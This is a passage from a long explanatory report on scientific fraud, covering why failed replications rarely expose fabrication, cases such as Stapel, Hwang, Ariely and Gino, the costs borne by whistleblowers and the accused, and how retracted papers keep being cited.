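Other scientists may find they can't repeat a false result that reviewers missed. This happened with Schön's devices, some of Stapel's effects and both of Ariely's retracted papers. But for good reasons, a failed replication rarely led anyone to suspect fabrication.

### Why a failure is weak evidence of fraud

Honest results fail to replicate for many reasons. Hyndman and Bisin list several in their paper on the deadlines experiment. The original finding may have been a fluke, and journals' preference for positive results makes this more likely. Participants in another place or decade may behave differently. The original researchers may also have tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked. In laboratory sciences, the second team may lack a skill that the first team never wrote down.

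Fabricated results often fail to replicate too, but a failed replication is good evidence of fabrication only if honest results seldom fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 published studies contain fabricated data and that 95% of those fail to replicate. The table shows the probability that a failed study contains fabricated data, at different failure rates for honest studies.

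| Share of honest studies that fail | Honest failures | Fabricated failures | Chance that a failed study is fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 19 | 16% |
| 50% | 490 | 19 | 3.7% |
| 75% | 735 | 19 | 2.5% |

In the bottom row, a failed replication barely changes the starting estimate of 2%. That row most closely matches social psychology, Stapel's field, where about 25% of studies replicated in a 2015 project, according to Replication Index.

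Identical random noise in two different experiments is much stronger evidence of fabrication. Suppose it appears in half of fabricated studies but in only one honest study in 1,000. It would then appear in ten fabricated studies and about one honest one, so a study with duplicated noise would have a 91% chance of being fabricated.

Further failed replications do little to expose fabrication, because later attempts would probably also fail if the original finding were an honest fluke. Repeated failures make it more certain that the effect isn't real, but they don't show where the original numbers came from.

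A successful replication doesn't show that the original data were real either, because someone who invents data can guess correctly. The 2002 deadlines paper reported that many people set themselves deadlines, and about nine in ten participants did so in Hyndman and Bisin's replication. Yet Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that someone had fabricated or severely tampered with the original experiment's data.

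### Failures that raised no alarm

CBS News' *Star Scientist Falls From The Heavens* reported that scientists at rival laboratories had difficulty reproducing Schön's work. Many physicists attributed this to his skill and materials. A physicist who failed to build one of his transistors learned only that her own device didn't work.

Scientists at IBM had another reason for doubt, because one of Schön's papers made claims that violated the known laws of physics. Its matter-of-fact tone struck them, and Tom Theis, IBM's director of physical sciences, said it read "as if these were expected results". He added that the transistor would have been revolutionary if anyone had reproduced it. But the investigation began only after physicists found the duplicated curves.

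Researchers also failed to repeat some of Stapel's effects. Colleagues who couldn't replicate his results tended to blame themselves, according to a news report on the interim inquiry excerpted in Behind the Black's *An investigation has concluded that a fired Dutch researcher falsified data*. Researchers who think they ran an experiment badly have little reason to publish it, so the next person to try it may not know about the earlier failure and may also blame themselves.

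Even published evidence against a finding may raise no suspicion. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 experiment by Nicholas Burger and colleagues, who offered participants $95 to log 75 hours of study over five weeks. More than 60% of those without intermediate deadlines finished, compared with about 40% of those with weekly deadlines. In 2020 Bisin and Hyndman also reported that deadlines worsened performance in a similar experiment.

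Neither team was trying to replicate the 2002 experiment, and the tasks were obviously different. Participants in the later experiments earned nothing for unfinished work, whereas those in 2002 could be paid for a partly corrected document, so a reader could reasonably have believed all three papers. Simine Vazire, editor-in-chief of *Psychological Science*, told Retraction Watch that she hadn't known of any earlier concerns about the integrity of the 2002 paper.

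Journals seldom retract a paper just because others can't repeat its results. *Preclinical data reproducibility for R&D*, a 2015 editorial about neuroscience, observes that unrepeatable results may influence a field for years. But investigating every failed replication would be hard to justify, because in the middle row of the table, a journal would investigate 490 honest studies to find 19 fabricated ones.

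### How known frauds came to light

Stroebe took the 40 fraud cases he cited in his criticism of the Stapel report from *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* (2012), which he wrote with Tom Postmes and Russell Spears. They also asked whether replication detects fraud in practice. According to *Addressing researcher fraud*, a 2024 paper that cites their work, the most common source of allegations is a whistleblower close to the research.

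The 40 cases were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to find rather than at random. Famous frauds with published inquiries are the easiest to find. If researchers can't repeat an invented result and quietly abandon it, nobody counts it as fraud.

The sample also can't show how well replication would work if scientists did it more often. AISSR, a social science institute at the University of Amsterdam, notes that few scholars try to replicate substantial parts of existing work, so replication would catch few frauds even if it were good at detecting them. Replication may also have played a part in cases reported by whistleblowers, because an insider may first become suspicious after failing to repeat a colleague's result.

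No newer count of comparable scope seems to exist. *Addressing researcher fraud* relies on Stroebe, Postmes and Spears and on a 2016 review, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. *Tools of the data detective*, a 2025 review of statistical methods for finding anomalies in psychology, reports that every fraud it examined came to light because individuals noticed odd results or data. A review of such methods is likely to feature such cases, so this doesn't show how common this route is. But more sleuths examine data files now than in 2012, and they might account for a larger share of exposed frauds in a new count.

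### The 2020 follow-up to the honesty paper

In March 2020 the five researchers who wrote the 2012 honesty paper and two others published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. In new experiments based on the earlier laboratory work, people who signed a form at the top were no more honest than those who signed at the bottom.

These failures were at most indirect evidence about the faked insurance data, which came from a different experiment in the 2012 paper. The insurance fraud was discovered because the authors published the old spreadsheet with their new results, so anonymous researchers could download and examine it. Data Colada credited the discovery to the posted data, as quoted in the blog post *A scandal in Tedhemia*.

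The failed replication was public for about 17 months between the follow-up and Data Colada's report. During that time, the 2012 researchers had no reason to expect a fraud allegation, since they suspected that faulty random assignment had caused the one oddity they had noticed.

The new results were also slow to reach the public. *A scandal in Tedhemia* points out that an NPR segment dated 17 February 2020 still recommended signing first, although a journal had received the follow-up in mid-2019. In the segment, Ariely, a co-author of both papers, said that "we've replicated it in all kinds of ways", including with US government procurement officers. NPR may have recorded the interview earlier, and Ariely may have been referring to other studies. But listeners couldn't weigh replications they had only heard about against the failures in the follow-up.

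### The 2026 replication of the deadlines study

Hyndman and Bisin had been interested in the deadlines paper for two decades before they published their replication. Hyndman told Retraction Watch that he asked for the data in 2006 just because he thought they might be useful for his own research. His concerns about the files grew over the following years.

In January 2014 the two economists asked the original authors for the experiment's materials. Wertenbroch replied that Ariely had run the studies at MIT, and Ariely said he no longer had the instructions.

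They also asked about a problem in the published results. Participants were supposed to earn 10 cents for each correction and lose $1 for each day they were late. Those with a single final deadline made an average of 71.1 corrections, worth $7.11, so anyone with that score who was eight days late in total would have owed money. By the paper's figures, many participants should have lost money, and the average payments didn't match the rule. Ariely recalled paying everyone at the end and never having to deal with the problem.

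Any reader could have made this calculation, but most had no reason to. Someone planning to repeat an experiment has to work out what each participant did and was owed, which can reveal inconsistencies.

Hyndman and Bisin did not have the original materials, so they had to reconstruct the task. They produced texts with the same online generator of postmodern prose and inserted 100 errors into each. Participants worked online, and the researchers showed them the pages as slightly rotated images to make spelling checkers harder to use. The table compares the original experiment with the version described in their April 2025 manuscript.

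| | Original experiment (2002) | Replication (run in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 124 |
| Payment per correction | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Penalty per day late | $1 | $2 |
| Participation fee | None, as Ariely recalled | $10, half of it held back against penalties |
| Participants who submitted all three texts | Apparently everyone | About 50 |
| Differences between deadline groups in corrections, lateness and pay | All statistically significant | None statistically significant |

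The replication found almost no sign of an effect. The F values for corrections, lateness and payment were 0.18, 0.35 and 0.22, all below the roughly 3.07 needed for statistical significance. Analyzing only the people who submitted all three texts did not change the conclusion.

The sample was large enough that chance was unlikely to hide an effect as big as the original. Hyndman and Bisin calculated that they needed 105 participants for a 90% chance of detecting even the original group difference that was hardest to detect. The original gap in corrections between people with weekly deadlines and people with a single final deadline was 2.5 standard deviations. With about 40 people in each group, chance would typically shift that gap by only about 0.22 standard deviations.

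The researchers also had evidence that participants had taken the task seriously. People who reported spending ten more minutes on a text found about 2.7 more errors, on average. An earlier run with 120 people in 2024 had produced nearly the same results. In that run they had assigned whole sessions to a deadline condition, so they repeated the experiment and assigned participants individually, as is the norm in psychology.

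The high dropout rate is harder to interpret. Hyndman and Bisin argue that people commonly drop out of studies they complete in their own time, so the apparent absence of dropouts in 2002 is surprising. But the difference in dropout may also mean that the two groups of students differed, or that the 2002 participants had stronger reasons to finish. The replicators acknowledged that the pandemic, the passage of time or an unknown difference in procedure could explain why their results differed.

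They did not accuse anyone of fraud. Hyndman told Retraction Watch that they mainly wanted to correct the scientific record, and that the replication stood on its own. Vazire said it "wasn't a basis for considering retraction or investigation". That was reasonable, given how many innocent explanations remained.

### From the replication to the data

Hyndman had sent the old files to Data Colada in August 2023, a week after Gino sued Simonsohn and his colleagues at the blog. They did some quick analyses and talked to the replicators, but they were busy with the lawsuit and did not pursue the matter further.

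Simonsohn and colleagues returned to the files after reading in a footnote to the forthcoming replication that Ariely had refused to let Hyndman and Bisin include their own analysis of the old data. The sleuths write that this motivated them to analyse the data fully. They sent their findings to both pairs of authors and to Vazire on 20 July 2026, five days after *Psychological Science* published the replication.

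The replication also gave them data from real people who had done nearly the same task. They could compare the old file with the new one instead of guessing how often people round their time estimates or how closely scores on one text predict scores on the next. A replication can therefore help a fraud inquiry even when its main result can't show whether fraud occurred.

Having the files had not been enough to expose the tampering. Hyndman had held them for 20 years, and Data Colada for just over three, before anyone published an analysis. Wertenbroch thought the sleuths' work was far more sophisticated than researchers without their experience could have managed. With enough time, the sleuths could perhaps have exposed the tampering in 2023 without a replication.

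Replication helped expose false data in both of Ariely's retracted papers because it led people with the right skills to examine the original files. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but AISSR cites a 2014 study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green as another example in which criticism and replication uncovered fraud.

Examining the files can also reveal problems in studies that nobody can repeat. Hyndman and Bisin considered it virtually impossible to replicate the MIT course experiment in the deadlines paper, because it had taken place in a classroom. The sleuths found 13 altered grades in the experiment's data by examining the spreadsheet and earlier versions of the paper.

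## Whistleblowers' accounts and studies of what reporting cost them

Replication rarely exposes fabrication by itself, so universities and journals rely heavily on people close to the research. Software can catch plagiarism and some statistical manipulation, but almost all other misconduct comes to light because peers discover and report it, according to *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct* (Horbach, Breit and colleagues, 2020). Junior researchers reported the misconduct in the Stapel and Hwang cases, and a doctoral student had early doubts about Gino's work.

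### The three researchers at Tilburg

The junior researchers who reported Stapel worked from his own data and first became suspicious because of a routine statistic. Univers' *Informers in the Stapel case speak out* describes how they looked at alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items in a questionnaire. They expected a value above 0.9 and found 0.45.

In a ten-item questionnaire with an alpha of 0.9, the average correlation between two items is about 0.47. With an alpha of 0.45, it is about 0.08, so a person's answer to one item barely predicts their answer to another. Levelt's committee later found the same weakness in Stapel's 2010 paper.

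A badly written questionnaire can also have a low alpha. The three knew what an accusation might lead to, so they did more calculations on Stapel's experiments before telling anyone in authority. They repeatedly found relationships that were different from, and less perfect than, the ones he had reported. Then they went to the head of his department.

At least two earlier groups had raised questions about Stapel without success. Levelt and his fellow chairs wrote that the fraud had become easier to detect over time, which may partly explain why the third group succeeded. The group's calculations probably helped too, because a number that a statistician can check is harder for a department head to dismiss than a feeling that a star's results are too good.

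Tilburg acted quickly once it had the evidence. Its rector chose full disclosure from the start, and because Stapel confessed promptly, the three whistleblowers avoided a long dispute over whether they were right.

### Ryu Young-joon

Ryu had trained as a doctor and joined Hwang's laboratory as a graduate student because he was interested in treating spinal cord injuries. Hwang asked him to lead the cloning team. *Whistleblower recalls price paid for revealing Hwang Woo-suk's scientific misconduct* (Kang, 2023) reports that Ryu became suspicious when Hwang claimed to have cloned a cow but had no research paper to support the claim.

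Ryu told Kang that everyone on the team knew something was wrong but nobody dared confront Hwang. That may be too sweeping, since some witnesses still vouched for two of the cell lines when the University of Pittsburgh investigated. Ryu was the second author of the 2004 paper but removed his name from the 2005 one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korean Cloning Scandal Takes Toll on Whistle-Blowers*.

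By 2005 he was training in neurosurgery at a cancer hospital in Seoul. He says he kept telling himself the matter was none of his business, until Hwang claimed that cloned cells could treat people with incurable diseases. In June he took his story to the broadcaster MBC. The producer met him after hours in an empty, locked office at the hospital.

Ryu knew from the inside how the cloning work was done, but the journalists still needed months to find other witnesses and have cells tested. Seoul National University announced its inquiry just over six months after his tip.

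Ryu left his hospital post in December 2005, while the university was still investigating. He told Kang that he took a leave of absence and that the hospital then refused to take him back. The hospital's head told the Los Angeles Times that Ryu had stopped coming to work, probably because of stress from constant phone calls, and so couldn't complete his training. An MBC executive said the hospital had been about to force him out. The accounts differ on the hospital's role, but in all of them he lost the job because of the scandal.

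Ryu was out of work for two years, with a wife and baby to support. He and his family spent six months in hiding, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. Hwang accused him and other junior researchers of faking the clones. Ryu retrained as a pathologist and is now a professor at Kangwon National University. The Center for Genetics and Society says he did not speak publicly about his role until December 2013. After a film about the scandal came out the following year, Hwang's supporters harassed him again, and he later had the telephone removed from his office.

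The young scientists who posted duplicated photographs online avoided most of this because they stayed anonymous, even after the university confirmed the fraud. MBC's journalists could not stay anonymous, and someone circulated a photograph of the programme's producer with his wife and four-year-old child, along with a message calling for people to kill all three.

### Zoé Ziani

Ziani was a doctoral student working on professional networking. Her adviser wanted her to build on a 2014 paper by Casciaro, Gino and Kouchaki, who also wrote the 2020 networking paper that Data Colada later challenged. The 2014 paper reported that networking for personal gain can make people feel physically dirty. Ziani writes in *A Post Mortem on the Gino Case* that she doubted the finding for more than a year before openly telling her adviser in 2018. The adviser dismissed her concerns and implied that she was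 making very serious accusations.

At that point Ziani suspected only that the authors had picked their best results. She began to suspect fabrication partly because the first study's p-value was so low. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. Someone who tries 20 independent analyses on data with no effect has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05, but only a 0.2% chance of getting one below 0.0001. Picking the best analysis therefore can't easily explain a very low p-value.

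A real effect can produce one, though. Ziani's argument also depended on her view that the effect was implausible because its psychological mechanism had repeatedly failed to replicate.

She included her criticism in her dissertation. According to her account, reproduced in the UCLA Faculty Association's *And yet more on the data manipulation affair* (2023), the three members of her committee said that criticism of a published paper did not belong there. She sent them a long letter asking them to point out anything inaccurate or unfair, and none replied. At her defence, external examiners objected that she couldn't criticise the study without having replicated it, though one called the criticism "brave and interesting".

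Two committee members then refused to approve the dissertation until she removed the criticism. One compared academic research to a conversation at a cocktail party, and Ziani's chapter to storming in and shouting insults. Ziani was afraid that she wouldn't graduate, so she submitted a version without the criticism. She later repeated the first study using the authors' original materials, failed to get the same result, and found serious anomalies when she compared the two data sets.

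This is Ziani's account, and her advisers may remember events differently. She says there is overwhelming evidence of fabricated data in papers whose data Gino was responsible for, but she does not claim that Gino committed fraud. Gino denies misconduct. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), who quotes Ziani's statement in a blog post of the same title, sympathises with her but adds that close inspection turns up data errors in almost any study, including sound ones.

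Data Colada took its evidence to Harvard about three years after Ziani's conversation with her adviser. Ziani had no inside access to Gino's data, so she was closer to a data sleuth than to a whistleblower. But her committee could withhold her degree, which gave it far more power over her than it would have had over an established critic.

### Why junior researchers notice problems and keep quiet

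Junior researchers do much of the work that involves handling evidence directly, such as entering answers, running analyses and preparing samples. A senior co-author may see only the finished graph. The former member of Hwang's laboratory who described the duplicate DNA tubes had extracted the DNA himself. Researchers with this access may still not suspect fraud. Most of Stapel's doctoral students worked with his data without realising that it was false.

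The same people depend on their seniors for degrees, references and contracts. Horbach and colleagues surveyed staff at eight European universities in 2017, and 194 people answered open questions about misconduct they had witnessed or heard about. The table shows how they responded to the misconduct and whether anything improved.

| Position | Reported the case | Did not report it | Talked to colleagues about it | Saw a constructive change |
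|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 67% | 29% | 7% | 34% |
| Associate professors | 37% | 53% | 11% | 23% |
| Postdocs | 35% | 61% | 35% | 22% |
| PhD students and teaching assistants | 39% | 51% | 29% | 17% |

Contract type made a similar difference, with 59% of people in permanent jobs reporting the case, compared with 31% of those on temporary contracts. Junior researchers often explained that they feared for their careers. Others doubted that managers would act, or didn't know where to report.

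Some of the gap may exist because the groups had seen different kinds of cases. Respondents reported 11 of 13 cases of fabrication but only 16 of 49 disputes over authorship, so any group that mostly saw authorship disputes would have a low reporting rate. The sample is also small and unrepresentative. Only 1,126 of about 20,800 academic staff took part in the survey, and professors were heavily overrepresented among those who described a case. Horbach and colleagues present the figures as a source of hypotheses, not as estimates for universities in general.

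### How often whistleblowers suffer

The most cited figures come from the United States in the 1990s. In a 1995 survey by the Research Triangle Institute, summarised in the Online Ethics Center's *Topics*, more than 60% of whistleblowers reported adverse consequences. *Whistleblowing in Science* (De Peuter and Storms, 2021) reviews this and later work, in which between 15% and 43% of whistleblowers, depending on the study, had felt pressure to drop their allegations. The most serious reprisals were the least common, but 12% of whistleblowers resigned.

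Many whistleblowers also suffer from stress. De Peuter and Storms cite a study in which half the whistleblowers had clinical levels of anxiety and depression. Most of the research on this took place outside science, and some of it covered only people who had gone public, so the rate may be lower among scientists who report a colleague privately.

The European survey seems to show the opposite. Only 7% of permanent staff described a negative outcome, and nobody on a temporary contract did. Horbach and colleagues concluded that people often cite fear of reprisals but that hardly any cases are known.

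The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because the surveys covered different people. The American survey covered people whose complaints had become misconduct cases, while the European one included any witness, even those who only spoke to a colleague. The European survey went to current university staff, so it would have missed most people who had left after reporting someone. Researchers who expect reprisals also tend to stay silent, so the experience of those who reported may understate the danger to those who didn't. Among the common types of misconduct, reporting fabrication had the highest rate of negative consequences, at 3 of 13 cases.

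Disappointment was much more common than punishment in the European survey. Vie's *How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct* (2020) counts 124 cases in which researchers took some action and classes only 30 as successful. It quotes some of the same answers as Horbach and colleagues, so it appears to draw on the same survey and doesn't independently confirm their results.

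Reporting a supervisor can also destroy a junior researcher's work, even if nobody retaliates. De Peuter and Storms describe a laboratory at the University of Wisconsin that closed because its head had falsified data. Most of the graduate students faced starting again almost from scratch, and three gave up research they had spent a combined 16 years on.

In 2019 one whistleblower received $33.8 million for exposing research fraud at Duke University, under an American law that gives people a share of the public money they help recover. Such awards are exceptional, but most whistleblowers in the American studies said they would report misconduct again. De Peuter and Storms nevertheless oppose a formal duty to report misconduct until institutions can protect whistleblowers. A duty would expose the most vulnerable researchers to reprisals, and there is little evidence that universities can protect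 them.

### Lawsuits against outside critics

The Data Colada authors are established professors at other universities, so neither Gino nor Harvard controlled their careers, but Gino could still sue them. Her defamation claims failed, but defending themselves took time the three would otherwise have spent on research. The lawsuit was one reason they left the files behind Ariely's deadlines paper largely unexamined for almost three years.

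The threat of a lawsuit also affects people with fewer resources. Ziani began her statement by saying that none of her opinions should be read as statements of fact, and the UCLA Faculty Association remarked that she didn't want to be sued. Litigation can draw in bystanders too. In *A new episode in the Francesca Gino case*, a 2026 post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, Andy King describes a constable arriving at his door with a subpoena from Harvard's lawyers, although he doesn't believe he has ever met Gino.

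*Defamation Claims Arising from Research Misconduct Cases* (2025), a guide for institutions, warns that people may threaten lawsuits to deter legitimate criticism or avoid a retraction. It also notes a growing number of allegations that seem politically motivated, and argues that scientists should not have to endure inaccurate media reports.

### People accused and then cleared

In the mid-1990s, about 70% of the closed cases in the Office of Research Integrity's files had ended without a finding of misconduct. The office commissioned a survey of people accused in such cases and received 54 completed questionnaires. Of the 52 people who answered the questions about negative consequences, 60% reported at least one. Among respondents, 37% had received threats of a lawsuit, 35% had faced further allegations, and three people said their employers had fired them.

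That 60% is close to the rate among whistleblowers, and the comparison is reasonable because the researchers modelled one questionnaire on the other. *The fallout* (Lubalin and Matheson, 1999) later examined both groups together. Both surveys relied on people's own accounts, and "cleared" meant only that the evidence did not show misconduct to be more likely than not. Some of those cleared had probably done nothing wrong, but there may also have been some whose misconduct could not be proved.

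The immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari is the best-known example of someone cleared after a long investigation. In 1994 the Office of Research Integrity charged her with 19 counts of misconduct. Discover's *Busting the Busters* reports that an appeals panel rejected every charge after a six-week hearing, where she could cross-examine her accusers for the first time. An investigation can be damaging even if the accused keeps their job. Herbert Needleman, who was also cleared, told Goodman, in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, that he had "no original ideas" while his case was pending.

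Gino's supporters make similar complaints about her treatment. Five tenured colleagues at Harvard Business School told the New York Times they had concerns about the process, according to Poets&Quants' *What a New York Times Reporter Came Away With* (2023). Some worried that freelance critics could now effectively start investigations. In Poets&Quants' *Taking Off the Gag* (2025), Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig argues that the university's rules "effectively gagged" her for almost all of four years. She had been defending herself publicly in court and on her website since 2023, though confidentiality may well have limited what she could say about the proceedings.

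In *New Yorker Rebuttal*, Gino also points out that every witness Harvard interviewed said they had never doubted the integrity of the data. This is relevant to her reputation among colleagues, but it is weak evidence about the data, because Stapel's co-authors had trusted him too.

American rules are meant to protect both the accused and the whistleblower. Institutions must keep the accused person's identity confidential as far as possible, let them respond to the allegations, and make diligent efforts to restore their reputation if the allegations are not proven. The Office of Research Integrity's *Responsible Whistleblowing* treats retaliation as obstruction of an investigation, but also says whistleblowers should respect confidentiality and give official procedures a chance to work.

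These protections can conflict when a whistleblower wants to remain anonymous and the accused wants to question them. The conflict is more serious when a case rests on what someone saw in a laboratory, because the accused needs to test that person's memory and motives. When the evidence is a data file, the accused can have their own expert examine it, and who first noticed the problem matters much less.

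## Citation and career studies of the damage after exposure

A false result can keep causing harm after it is exposed because other researchers have already cited it, included it in meta-analyses or planned experiments around it. The fabricator's students and colleagues may lose years of work, and people who never met the fabricator may have acted on the result.

### From an honesty declaration to tax forms

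The idea in the 2012 honesty paper spread well beyond the laboratory. In *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) presented signing at the beginning as an easy way to discourage lying on official forms. The idea appealed to governments because moving a signature line costs almost nothing.

By 2020 peer-reviewed publications had cited the paper 345 times. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, add that governments around the world had spent time and effort putting it into practice. They describe three trials:

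| Place | What the trial compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A local authority in the United Kingdom | Signing at the top or at the bottom | No significant difference |
| Guatemala | An extra signature prompt before an online tax form, or no extra prompt | No improvement in tax collection |
| United States | A signature at the start of a form, or no signature | Vendors declared higher median sales |

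Only the British trial tested the paper's main claim. The American result was reported without further statistics and suggests at most that a signature is better than none.

The paper also took up other researchers' time. Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and Max Bazerman set out to extend the finding to online forms. Their first four experiments, with 2,037 participants, found no effect. By the end of a direct replication with the original authors, they had run six experiments with 5,794 participants. They also found that other researchers had made signing first a control condition in their own studies.

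The faked insurance data are only partly responsible for all this, since the 2012 paper also reported two laboratory experiments. But the insurance experiment was the only one with real customers, which probably made the idea more persuasive to officials.

### How one false study shifts an average

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. In an invented example, nine honest studies of equal size find an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Adding a fabricated study of the same size with an effect of 2.5, as large as the gap in Ariely's deadlines experiment, raises the average to 0.34, and removing it brings the average back to 0.1.

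Removing the study doesn't help anyone who has already relied on the wrong average. A researcher who expects an effect of 0.34 would need about 136 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true effect is 0.1, an experiment of that size has only about a 13% chance of detecting it, so it will probably fail and the researcher won't be able to explain why. An 80% chance would require about 1,570 people per group.

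A fabricated study can also distort an average by being very large, because meta-analysts usually give larger studies more weight. The fabricated insurance data covered 13,488 policies and showed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations towards honesty, while the six later experiments, which were genuine, averaged roughly zero. Pooling all seven and weighting them by the number of participants would have given an average of about 0.14.

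Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, now routinely checks for reviews that rely on retracted papers. Retraction Watch published *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* alongside a report that these checks had found scores of retracted papers in Cochrane reviews. Neither count measures how often the false results mattered. A review may cite a retracted paper without including its data in an average, and an invention may work even if its patent cites one.

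### Citations after retraction

Retraction reduces citations but doesn't end them. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared 11,788 biomedical papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with other papers from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. Two years after retraction, they received 0.47 times as many, a relative fall of nearly two-thirds. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) cites an earlier study that found a fall of about 60%.

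About one in 200 biomedical papers published between 2000 and 2023 cited a paper in a year after its retraction. Some of these may have been finished before the retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) allows for this by counting only citations published at least a year after retraction. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, 53% had at least one such citation. The mean was 5.6 citations per paper but the median was 1, and one paper received 637 of the 2,210 citations.

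A citation of a retracted paper is harmless if it warns readers of the retraction, but few do. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) is the largest of three studies that checked this. Manusights (2026) summarises another from 1998, and Lab Manager describes a third, which examined citations to a single clinical trial. That trial reported that omega-3 fatty acids reduced signs of inflammation in people with a chronic lung disease, and the journal retracted it in 2008 because the data were falsified.

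| Study | Retracted papers | Later citations examined | Share mentioning the retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 study summarised by Manusights | 235 | 299 | 6.4% |
| Hsiao and Schneider | 7,813 | 13,252 | 5.4% |
| Omega-3 trial | 1 | 112 | 4% |

The samples from 1998 and 2022 differ too much to establish a trend, though their similar figures suggest little progress. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* cites two studies in which the share of citations acknowledging a retraction rose steadily. Hsiao and Schneider found that authors described retracted papers in much the same way before and after retraction, though citations to old retracted papers eventually stopped.

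The omega-3 trial also shows how a result can spread indirectly. Between 2006 and 2019, 148 publications cited it directly, and another 2,542 cited those publications. Most of the 2,542 may not have depended on the trial, but a reader who checks only their reference lists for retractions would miss the trial.

Famous results seem easier to correct. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) reports that retractions of highly cited papers attract more attention, and that these papers then lose a larger share of their citations than less-cited papers do. Hwang's cloning papers may therefore mislead fewer scientists today than an obscure fabricated paper whose retraction nobody noticed. This is an inference from the general pattern, because the study didn't single out Hwang's papers.

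Some retractions come too late to have much effect on citations. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 preprint about clinical trials from one research group. Journals published retractions and other notices an average of five years after the papers appeared, about when citations were peaking. The preprint found no effect on citation rates, perhaps partly because some of the notices were milder than a retraction.

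Authors may also miss a retraction because databases disagree about which papers have been retracted. According to Enago's *Why Retractions Don’t Reach the Papers That Cite Them*, researchers compiled 49,924 publications that at least one of four major databases listed as retracted, and all four agreed on only 3%. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in which journals the databases cover.

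Retracted papers also end up in AI training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* searched peS2o, a collection of academic papers used to train language models, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022. It found about a third of them, including nearly half of those in health and biology. A model could learn a claim from one of these papers without learning that the journal had retracted it, though the papers' presence doesn't show that any model repeats the false results.

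### Students, collaborators and egg donors

Stapel's doctoral students were among the people his fraud hurt most. In two of the theses he supervised, every chapter relied on data he had made up, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research*. Journals also retracted articles that his students needed to compete for jobs.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, found that after a scientist had a paper retracted, citations to their earlier, unretracted work fell by 10% on average, compared with the work of similar scientists who had no retraction. Readers apparently took the retraction as evidence about the rest of the scientist's work. The paper also found that eminent scientists suffered a larger penalty than others, but only when the retraction was for fraud or misconduct rather than an honest mistake.

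Citations to innocent colleagues fall nearly as much. Hussinger and Pellens (2019), in *Guilt by association*, studied people who had previously worked with a scientist guilty of misconduct but had no connection to the misconduct. These collaborators received 8–9% fewer citations afterwards than a comparison group.

Hussinger and Pellens attribute the fall in citations to stigma. Part of the fall could also occur because disgraced scientists who stop publishing no longer cite their old colleagues. Either way, researchers who expose a collaborator can damage their own record, which gives them another reason to stay silent.

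Fraud can also harm whole fields. Mohasel Arjomandi cites a 2015 study in which articles related to a retracted paper lost 5–10% of their citations, and new research and funding moved away from the topic. That shift may be sensible if the false result was the main reason to study the topic, but it can also penalise honest related work. The time that other laboratories lost trying to build Schön's devices is harder to measure, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts.

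The women who gave eggs to Hwang's project took a physical risk. Donating eggs usually involves hormone injections followed by a minor operation, and the hormones can cause painful and occasionally dangerous swelling of the ovaries. His team used at least 515 eggs for the two human cloning papers and produced no cloned stem cell line.

### The audit by Gino's co-authors

The allegations against Gino put her co-authors in a difficult position, even those who had never used data from her. One of them, Katy Milkman, told Engber that such an association "could ruin your life". *A Post Mortem on the Gino Case* notes that about a dozen people had written five or more papers with Gino, and that some of them were junior researchers who were probably under intense stress.

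Six of Francesca Gino's co-authors, including Uri Simonsohn of Data Colada, set up the Many Co-Authors Project in 2023 to establish where the data in her papers had come from. Simonsohn told Behavioral Scientist that he knew junior researchers whose work with Gino used no data from her, and he wanted to protect them from suspicion. The organizers invited 143 people who had written 138 papers with her to say, for each study, whether she had been involved in collecting the data. They also asked those who said yes or weren't sure whether they had ever held the raw data and whether they could reproduce the results.

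The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Business School Professor Francesca Gino’s Research Collaborators Launch ‘Many Co-Authors Project’* (2023) reports that 111 people had responded by the time the answers went online that November. For one paper with three studies, for example, Many Co-Authors shows that three co-authors all answered that Gino collected none of the data. The organisers did not check the answers, so each entry is only as reliable as the people who supplied it.

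Gino's lawyer called the project a "witch hunt" run by people involved in her lawsuit, in which Simonsohn was a defendant. Gino complained that the organisers had kept her uninformed for months. One co-author told the Crimson that the site pressured people to take part by showing who had submitted data and who hadn't. That pressure probably raised the response rate, but it also gave people a reason to answer even when they were unsure.

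The project prompted at least one retraction of a paper for which Gino had collected data, according to a press report quoted in Science Surf's *When the empire strikes back*. But the most striking discoveries, described in Engber's (2024) *The Business School Scandal That Just Keeps Getting Bigger*, concerned data with no apparent link to Gino. Juliana Schroeder, a Berkeley professor and one of the project's six organisers, made them when she went back to the raw data behind all seven papers she had written with Gino.

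One of the seven was a 2016 paper claiming that a small ritual calms people before they perform. In one experiment, researchers supposedly measured the heart rates of 167 students before they sang karaoke. In the spreadsheet, the final readings rose from one row to the next for more than 100 consecutive students, although heart rates should vary unpredictably between rows. According to the retraction notice, such streaks were unlikely to have occurred naturally. The notice named another co-author as having run the experiment but suggested that someone else might have handled the numbers, and it didn't say whether anyone had fabricated them.

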